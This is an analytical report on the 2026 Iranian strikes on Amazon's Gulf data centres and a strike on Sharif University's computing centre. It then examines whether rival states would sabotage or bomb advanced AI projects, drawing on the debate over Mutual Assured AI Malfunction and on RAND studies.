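Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing power and storage. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres. AWS has three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and three in Bahrain, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). Customers who spread their work over several zones should be able to carry on when one fails.

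AWS (2026) reported in its public incident log that "objects" struck a data centre in the UAE at about 4.30 p.m. local time on Sunday 1 March and started a fire. The fire brigade cut off the power, including the backup generators, so even undamaged equipment stopped. Amazon's main storage service kept running, because it can survive the loss of a whole zone.

The next morning AWS began investigating faults in a Bahrain zone and a second UAE zone within three minutes of each other. With two of the three UAE zones down, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed, and customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. Fortune (2026) lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the disrupted services.

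At first AWS mentioned only power problems and unidentified objects. About 36 hours after the first impact, it confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a nearby drone strike had damaged its Bahrain facility. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

Reports date these strikes differently. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) dates all three to 1 March, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* dates the second and third to 2 March. The time difference may explain this, since it was still the evening of 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle when the second and third sites failed.

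The hits on the UAE sites were probably deliberate, because stray drones would be unlikely to land on two separate Amazon facilities within 18 hours. In Bahrain the drone missed the building, so the damage alone does not show what the Iranians were aiming at, but Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that they had targeted the facility. Fortune describes these as the first air strikes believed to have deliberately targeted data centres.

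### The later attacks on Bahrain

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. In a statement on the night of Monday 23 March, Amazon asked customers to keep moving their work elsewhere, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Amazon blamed the conflict in general terms and did not mention a strike. The public log did not list a new event either, as w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) points out, so it is unclear whether the buildings were damaged again.

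AWS's whole Bahrain region became unavailable in April when a second zone there was disrupted, as AWS later confirmed. According to the news site Parameter, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 American technology companies as military targets on 31 March and attacked Amazon in Bahrain on a Wednesday, apparently the next day. Parameter is a weak source, but other evidence fits its account. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that the Guards claimed an attack on an AWS building, and that Bahrain's Interior Ministry announced a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack.

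*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) wrongly dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, probably because AWS issued a status update that day.

The Guards claimed another strike on 21 July, saying that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. Altawell (2026) notes in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could verify this. NDTV reported another claim, made on a Friday and apparently in the same week, that the Guards had destroyed the company's "intelligence data centre building". It also mentioned a claim from the Wednesday. Unless the Guards meant different buildings each time, they claimed to have destroyed the same data centre at least three times between April and July.

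| Date in 2026 | Place | What Amazon or a government confirmed | What Iran claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | UAE | Drones directly hit two facilities | Responsibility for the strikes |
| 2 March | Bahrain | A drone strike nearby damaged one facility | A deliberate attack on the facility |
| About 23 March | Bahrain | The conflict disrupted the region | No specific claim known |
| April, probably the 1st | Bahrain | Amazon lost a second zone; Bahrain reported a fire at a company's facility | Data centre "attacked and destroyed" |
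| 21 July | Bahrain | Nothing | Cruise missiles destroyed the site |
| Later in July | Bahrain | Nothing | At least one further strike |

Goldman reports that satellite images showed extensive damage to the Bahrain facility, but the damage could date from April. AWS added nothing to its log in July. By then the region had been out of service for months, so a July strike could have wrecked equipment or undone repairs but could hardly have interrupted any customer's service.

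### The data Amazon could not recover

On 30 April AWS announced that its Bahrain region was unavailable and that its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications. It stopped charging for the affected services and expected repairs to take several months.

On 15 September, AWS wrote in two log entries that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and "exceeded" what its services could withstand. AWS was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones. In March it had described one of those as working normally, and it did not explain what had happened since.

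The company promised to replace the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and to report on its plans for Bahrain in early 2027. It did not say that it was abandoning the sites, although some headlines could give that impression. By mid-November it had posted nothing further about the UAE or Bahrain.

Most customers lost little data because AWS told them to move out after the first strikes, about a month before the second Bahrain zone failed. But MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, told its customers in a notice titled *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they had no way to recover data still held only in Bahrain.

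A company with AI model weights stored in Bahrain could have copied them out that month, as a bank did with its accounts, but it could not have copied the chips.

### Iran's target lists

Early in the war, the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, according to Goldman. It included sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. The announcement of 31 March instead named 18 companies, which according to Parameter included Apple, Meta and Tesla.

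Iran's explanations for attacking Amazon varied. In March Fars said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting American military and intelligence work. Fars probably meant that Iran wanted to expose a role it already assumed, not to find out whether the Americans depended on the facility. The translation may also be poor.

Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes a statement, apparently from April, in which the Guards called the attack a reprisal for assassinations. They said they had warned that they would attack "American intelligence companies specializing in information technology" if the killings continued. In July they instead cited the reported American strike on the unfinished nuclear power station at Darkhovin, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*.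 Goldman writes that they also justified the July attack by citing Amazon's work for US military intelligence.

These explanations are compatible. The killings and Darkhovin were supposed to explain why Iran attacked when it did, and the military work why it chose Amazon.

### Military work or economic damage

Fortune reports that the American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. Amazon also shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Iran says it may attack any facility in the Middle East that American forces use for strikes on Iran, which could include the data centres of a cloud company with military contracts.

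AWS customers can choose among regions worldwide, so Amazon's contracts do not show that the Pentagon relied on Bahrain or the UAE. Fortune says it is not known whether the strikes affected any American military computing. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

Iran's other targets suggest that it also wanted to do economic damage. Goldman describes a strategy of responding to American military power with economic harm, in which Iran attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions across the Gulf. The National adds Emirates Global Aluminium and QatarEnergy to the targets. A data centre suits this strategy because it is expensive, many businesses depend on it, and a cheap drone can disable it. Tesla's inclusion on the list of companies also makes more sense if the Guards wanted to threaten well-known American businesses, whether or not those businesses supported the war.

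The July strikes fit the military explanation worst. Amazon had already said publicly that its Bahrain region was not working, so the building was unlikely to be playing the "major role" in American intelligence that the Guards attributed to it. The Pentagon might have had a separate arrangement there that Amazon's public log did not cover, but there is no evidence of one. The Guards may have just wanted a conspicuous American target within range. According to Capacity, a trade publication, the Guards also aimed the same barrage at American air defences and radars in Bahrain, so they were still attacking military targets.

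One drone strike on a data centre could hurt the Gulf economy and perhaps the Pentagon too. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that a data centre can hold military data and serve commercial customers at the same time. The evidence that Iran meant to hurt the economy is stronger than the evidence that it meant to hurt the Pentagon, because Iran attacked many Gulf businesses that had no obvious part in American military computing. The military contracts probably helped Iran choose among American companies and gave it a public justification.

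Outsiders could not see what was running on Amazon's machines, just as they cannot be sure what a dual-use nuclear plant is for. If Iran assumed that the Bahrain site was used for military work, Amazon could have disproved this only by revealing its customers' work, which it would have been very reluctant to do.

### The strike on Sharif University of Technology

Early on 6 April, an air strike hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's leading universities. The main account is an open letter by the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy. He blames a "direct US-Israeli airstrike" and says it destroyed servers, other digital infrastructure and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026).

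The letter describes the whole war as a joint American and Israeli attack and does not establish which country's aircraft carried out the strike. Goldman writes that the United States responded to Iran's attacks by hitting an Iranian data centre, which he does not name. If he means the one at Sharif, the strike was American and at least partly a reprisal. Neither account includes an explanation from the attacker.

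Tajrishy calls the strike an attack on civilian infrastructure, which implies that the centre had no military purpose. He does not directly discuss in the letter whether Iran's armed forces used it. Since he was asking universities abroad to condemn the strike, he had good reason to leave out any military work and to emphasise the losses. Israel had bombed research sites in the same war because it believed scientists there were working on weapons. This is a guess, but the attackers may have had a similar reason for striking Sharif.

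He also writes that the United States and Israel had struck more than 30 educational and academic institutions in five weeks. If that is right, the attackers may have hit the computing centre as one of many university targets, without any special interest in computing.

Sharif's data loss may have been worse than Amazon's, even though the university had far less data. AWS had warned its customers to make copies abroad, and most had somewhere to put them. Making copies abroad would have been harder for a university in a country under bombardment and sanctions. Tajrishy's letter suggests that some of the research data existed nowhere else, though he does not say how much the university had backed up.

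### Private and public targets

Amazon, a private company, and Sharif, a public university, both lost data centres to air strikes. Private ownership did not protect Amazon. There is no sign that Sharif was attacked because it is publicly owned, but no reason was stated for the attack, so this cannot be ruled out.

Iran's wider campaign gives a better comparison, because the same attacker chose all the targets. Iran attacked Amazon and two companies owned by Gulf governments, QatarEnergy and Emirates Global Aluminium. In each case, it seems to have wanted to damage the economy of a country that hosted American forces. If Bahrain's government had owned the data centre and rented it to the same customers, Iran would have had nearly all the same reasons to attack.

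The owner's nationality mattered more. In their statements, the Guards repeatedly call Amazon an American company, and Reddie said that to Iran it "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". In the nuclear cases, attackers targeted private firms because a hostile government would use what the firms made. Iran may have put some companies on its lists just because they were American and valuable. A private AI developer could therefore become a target in wartime even if it avoided working with its own government's armed forces.

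Location also mattered, because Iran's drones could reach Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, while those in the United States would have been much harder to bomb. Similarly, the bombers who wanted to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme had found its European suppliers easier to reach than its enrichment plant.

### The effect on insurance and investment

The outages affected some banking operations, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters article carried by The Times of Israel. The longer-lasting economic effect may be on data centres not yet built. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering their projects and that some insurers were not comfortable with certain risks. Goldman adds that insurance costs have risen sharply and that some owners may be unable to get cover. Insurers' decisions affect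 projects far from the fighting, because lenders usually want a building insured before they help pay for it.

The Gulf states had planned to become a major centre for AI, alongside the United States and China. According to Goldman, six of them promised to invest over $2 trillion in AI projects with American partners, and had to give up the Chinese equivalents in return. This tied their AI industry more closely to the United States shortly before it went to war with Iran, their neighbour.

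Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI project because of the attacks. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* identifies the project as Stargate UAE, a planned campus of about 26 square kilometres that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco are among the partners. The UAE is considering spreading the buildings across the country, putting some underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing weapons to shoot down drones and missiles.

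Each of these measures has drawbacks. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to destroy in one raid, but also harder to use together to train a single large model. Brookings warns that strong walls and air defences are costly and may not stop a long series of attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can also stop a large cluster of chips by hitting its cooling equipment, transformers or generators, which are difficult to protect. Iran put its most important centrifuges inside a mountain, but they used far less power and gave off far less heat than a 5-gigawatt computing campus would.

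Philip Wray, who heads the property business of the insurer MSIG USA, also thinks owners can do little to harden data centres against bombs and drones. The usual protection is to keep spare capacity elsewhere. That worked in the UAE on 1 March, when Amazon lost one zone, but failed the next morning, when it lost a second.

If the UAE installs interceptors, a campus built for American technology companies will depend on a government's weapons for its safety. The attacks could therefore bring private data centres closer to state custody, even if companies still own the chips. Gulf governments still have the money and desire to build, so the attacks have probably made their AI plans slower and more expensive without ending them.

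### Whether anyone meant to hold back a rival's AI

Iran had been under attack for a day when one of its drones first hit an Amazon data centre, so its strikes in the Gulf are weak evidence about preventive attacks in peacetime. They would still be a useful precedent for attacks on state-held AI if Iran had been trying to stop the United States or the Gulf states from gaining a future capability.

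There is little evidence that Iran wanted to slow American AI development. According to Amazon's log, the strikes disrupted Bedrock, a service through which customers use AI models, and SageMaker, which customers use to build their own. But the log lists more than 100 disrupted services, including email and databases, so the disruption to AI services is what one would expect from any serious damage to an Amazon region. American companies develop their leading models mainly in the United States, so destroying a data centre in Bahrain would have deprived some customers of a convenient place to run those models but done almost nothing to delay the development of new ones.

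There is a stronger case that Iran wanted to hold back the Gulf's AI industry. Helima Croft, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told CNN that the attacks and threats "work to undermine confidence" in the region as a place for AI investment. The changes to the UAE's plans support her view of the effect but do not show that Iran intended it. Iran's statements about Amazon concern military support and revenge rather than the Gulf's future in AI. Even if Iran did intend the effect, its motive would most likely have been economic, since attacks on refineries and tourism also undermined confidence in the region.

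The strike on Sharif could have been an attempt to set back Iranian AI if the computing centre supported important AI work, but Tajrishy's letter mentions none. Iran was also not a leading AI developer, so the United States and Israel had much less reason to fear its next model than its uranium or its missiles. If the centre did run AI services for the government, the attackers might have wanted to disable them for the rest of the war, as they might a telephone exchange. Such an attack would not be preventive, because it would target a capability Iran already had.

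## Whether rivals would attack an advanced AI project

There is no known preventive attack on an AI project. Iran attacked Amazon, but probably not to hold back anyone's future AI. We therefore have to use theory and comparison with the nuclear cases to judge whether rivals would make such an attack. Since 2025 most of the debate has been about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that rivals will sabotage any project that could let one state dominate the rest.

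### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their argument has four premises:

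1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons quickly enough to overpower its rivals. It might even cancel out their nuclear weapons, for example by locating their submarines or shooting down their missiles.
2. If that state lost control of its superintelligence, every other state would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
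3. Rivals can disable the project, because it depends on enormous data centres and on companies that are easy to spy on.
4. The developer cannot protect the project at a reasonable price. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that any state racing for superintelligence must expect a rival to disable its project before it is finished, and that this expectation should discourage states from racing at all.

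The first premise depends on a small lead becoming a very large one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. A country that started a few months ahead might then end up far ahead.

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect attacks to escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then move on to covert sabotage that spoils a training run or makes the finished model worse than expected. If that failed, it might launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

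*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage. As evidence that fear of a rising rival can lead governments to consider an attack, it cites American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It also says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. These precedents don't strongly support the paper's theory that rivals would attack an advanced AI project, because the United States dropped its plans, nobody acted on Russell's proposal, and Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only some months.

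Hendrycks and his co-authors base their model for keeping the peace on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could still destroy it in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI powers to agree similarly not to fortify their data centres. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

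*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", though the strikes on Iran would usually be called preventive rather than preemptive. The reply was written three months after the bombing of June 2025. The Iranian case shows that states will attack a programme they fear, but it gives little reason to expect stability, since a much larger war followed and inspectors still cannot account for the uranium.

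### Delaney's estimate of one in four

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy roughly quantifies the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker. He adds that Russia might have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot compete in AI any other way.

| Premise | Probability | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it |
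|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
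| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% | Americans would rather avoid a world war than achieve dominance | They may think China is bluffing, or move the work to protected sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Delaney calls this the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already includes a six-month delay. On his numbers, the chance of that delay is therefore 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 per cent is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way. The rest of the 42 per cent, about 17 per cent, is the chance of a more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down.

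The calculation also omits the outcome deterrence is meant to produce, in which the threat of attack alone persuades the United States not to race.

The 60 per cent for the second premise looks high. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes, so most of the 60 per cent must come from cyberattacks and other deniable sabotage. To count, these attacks would have to delay the United States by six months, which is about how long American intelligence agencies think the open bombing of June 2025 delayed Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", so these companies may be easier to sabotage than Iranian enrichment plants. But they also have far more money than Iran for repairs and replacements.

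### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

A state can only sabotage a dangerous project if it notices the project before it is finished. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could do this reliably. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.
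- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can collect and check their evidence.
- At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, many at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- The necessary spying could itself cause a crisis, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make about China. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might fail to notice a new kind of model and do nothing until China was far ahead. Debs and Monteiro's theory of hidden nuclear programmes also predicts mistaken attacks when a state cannot see what its rival is building.

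Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers would accompany any race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. They add that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. Their first point is reasonable, but the prediction that states will disable dangerous projects is still less reliable if they cannot tell those projects from harmless ones.

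Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think states could demand them by threatening sabotage. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage over activity it could not detect until inspections began. To avoid this, the state would have to threaten something else that the rival values, and Abecassis knows of no precedent for that.

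The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed in 2023 that countries agree to stop developing the most advanced AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such an attack would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM does not require one. Abecassis's essay gives his own views, not MIRI's.

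### Red lines

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at a rival using thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research.

Abecassis thinks this is too late. By then the project might be very close to a decisive advantage, so a rival would have to detect it and respond almost at once. It might also be hard to tell when a country had crossed the line. AI already speeds up researchers' work and will probably do more of it each year, so a developer could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could monitor both, but drawing the line this early would delay some of AI's benefits.

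Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Even if a state misread its rival's intentions, an early act of mild sabotage would show the state that it had gone too far.

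Ambiguous threats probably deter cyberattacks on a power grid better than they deter AI research. A government that wants to avoid provoking a nuclear-armed state can leave that state's grid alone, but an AI developer has commercial reasons to improve its models a little every month and may not know which improvement will alarm Beijing or Moscow.

### Delay and deterrence

Even with a clear red line, the threat must be serious enough to deter. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from punishment, which makes the rival suffer even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but could not guarantee its failure, because developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. He notes that even Stuxnet probably missed most of the centrifuges it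 could have hit.

He has also seen players play the United States and China in simulated crises. They often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage or even bombing stopped AI development, though he admits his sample is small.

A state that expects to dominate the world may well accept a delay. Abecassis concludes that the attacker would then have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

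Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat of sabotage would make that state spend money on protection, and if it ignored milder attacks, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original one, that a rival would disable the project before it was finished. It is also easier to believe, because sabotage and strikes against nuclear programmes have usually delayed them somewhat and seldom ended them.

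### Escalation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually see it coming and tell who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to destroy the attacker. None of this is certain when the supposed provocation is a research project and the response is sabotage that may fail.

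The two kinds of deterrence also have different triggers. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first because of what a rival is developing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked, because a developer has reason to fear sabotage from anyone.

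This answers part of the criticism, but Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the attacker has to fear retaliation. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

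An attacker could reduce that danger by staying anonymous, but its sabotage would then be a poor warning, because the victim would not know who was responsible or what they wanted. A developer that mistook the damage for an ordinary fault would learn nothing from it. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to work without attribution and also to communicate a red line, but it is hard for the same attack to do both.

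Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised related objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after MAIM appeared. They argued that the threat of attack is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that if one country reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it could prevent the attack. Until then, each would study the other's research for signs of danger, and a misunderstanding could start a war. They called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

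An attacker might need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but it might need to hit only one or two to stop a single training run, if the developer had put most of its best chips in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja have the narrower aim in mind. The smaller attack would gain less time, however, because the country could move the work to its other data centres.

Rehman and colleagues also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the real coercion is a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Israel defended its 1981 raid on Osirak in much the same way, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The reply is stronger if superintelligence would give one state power over all the others, but most of the critics doubt that it would.

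Mazarr doubts that rivals would attack an advanced AI project because he expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly. It might transform computer programming years before it transforms biology or military strategy, and new discoveries would still take time to test and manufacture. Neither the United States nor China would then face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. He accepts that their leaders might believe otherwise, but so far he sees little sign that they do.

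### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied what could lead to a preventive attack, without assuming that either side had adopted MAIM. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a lower standard than superintelligence. Their framework has four variables:

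- how large and lasting a shift in power the attacker expects;
- how well an attack would work;
- what an attack would cost the attacker;
- whether the attacker thinks a later conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

Even a state that expects to fall far behind has little reason to attack if the attack would fail, or if the rival seems unlikely to exploit its advantage. American planners made a similar judgement about China in 1963 and 1964.

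Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They kept both conclusions in a later version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The nuclear record fits this second finding well. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons when it bombed Osirak and Al Kibar, and the United States and Israel both had them when they attacked Iran. In each case, a country with the bomb was trying to keep a rival from getting one. Egypt planned to bomb Dimona in 1967, before Israel had an arsenal, to prevent a monopoly, but it did not carry out the plan. One likely reason for this pattern is that a country with the bomb usually has stronger forces and less to fear from retaliation.

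This fits poorly with MAIM, whose supporters mostly expect the country that is behind to attack the leader. The evidence suggests that an attack is more likely to come from a country that has just reached AGI and wants to stop its rivals from catching up. That country might also have the most capable AI to help it plan and carry out the sabotage.

Whether rivals would attack depends heavily on what their leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND version as saying that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma because leaders who understand how powerful AI may become can prepare for it, but may also be more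 willing to attack.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This may make preventive war less likely for a while, although it also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. If a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves, however, leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

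Hendrycks and Khoja think governments already know enough. Spies and military hackers routinely study rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake, so someone has probably prepared an attack on AI data centres. Political leaders would decide whether to carry it out, and they have often refused to use plans their officials had prepared.

### Surviving an attack

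Since nobody can be sure what a rival believes, some RAND researchers want to make AI development harder to disrupt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks. A state can protect its projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals with openness or shared technology. It is hard to make a convincing threat to retaliate for sabotage or an assassination that nobody admits to.

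Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take up the first of these in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The strategy is meant to let the United States withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI without having to win the race or slow it down. It would make the country's AI industry more resilient, so an attack would achieve less. It would also develop defences against new weapons a rival's AI might produce, so falling behind for a time would not be disastrous. The United States would then have less reason to attack first.

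The idea comes partly from the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once each had forces that could survive one. Mazarr also uses these forces as his model, and suggests combining resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

Burdette and Demelash recommend several dispersed and protected data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few sites. Supporters of MAIM recommend nearly the opposite. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that even a rumour of fortification would convince rivals that a country was preparing to dominate them.

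Fordow's depth protected it from Israel's bombs but also led Israel to seek American help, so the case gives some support to both sides. Ordinary precautions such as spare power supplies and backup sites are less likely to cause alarm, because commercial customers want them anyway. An underground data centre for training one very large model would be much harder to explain on commercial grounds.

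If a country announced that it would soon be safe from attack, a frightened rival might attack while it still could.

### How an AI project differs from a nuclear programme

#### Copyable weights

Unlike centrifuges, which a country has to rebuild if they are destroyed, a trained model survives the bombing of a data centre if a copy is stored elsewhere. An attacker who wanted lasting results would therefore have to destroy scarce chips or act before training was complete.

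A worried rival is also less likely to attack if it can easily steal the model's weights instead. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article counted theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Pakistan's bomb programme benefited from stolen centrifuge designs but still needed years to build the machines, whereas a government with stolen weights and enough chips could use the model at once. Delaney notes that a shortage of chips might still leave China behind. Even so, theft would be much less likely than bombing to provoke a war.

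#### Gradual progress

Nuclear programmes also progress gradually, but they pass milestones that everyone can recognise, such as starting up a reactor, accumulating enough uranium for a bomb, or testing one. Attackers often treated these milestones as deadlines, as Israel did with the start-up of the reactors at Osirak and Al Kibar.

AI development has no agreed point that would serve as a deadline for an attack. The start of a large training run might serve, but a developer may start many of them, and an outsider cannot tell in advance which will produce a dangerous model. Without a deadline, a cautious leader can always wait for better evidence, which should make attacks less common, but a fearful leader could be tempted to attack very early. Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues in the RAND volume that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more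 dangerous than AGI itself. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagrees in the same volume, arguing that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

#### Visibility

American analysts needed photographs from inside Al Kibar to establish that it was a reactor. A very large data centre is much easier to find because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat. It is harder to find out what its chips are doing, because they could serve customers one month and automate AI research the next without any change visible in satellite images.

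Writing about arms control in the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often practically identical. Monitoring AI would mean looking into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware.

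Poor visibility into a rival's AI project should discourage bombing by governments that demand good evidence first, as George W. Bush did when he considered bombing Al Kibar. It may do less to prevent sabotage, for which he seems to have required less evidence.

#### Nuclear-armed rivals

None of the countries whose nuclear plants were bombed had nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and Russia have many. This is the best reason to expect that none of the three would openly bomb another's data centres. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same RAND volume that AGI is unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence. Even a very capable AI could not test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off computer networks. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion, so it would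 have less reason to attack the leader's project.

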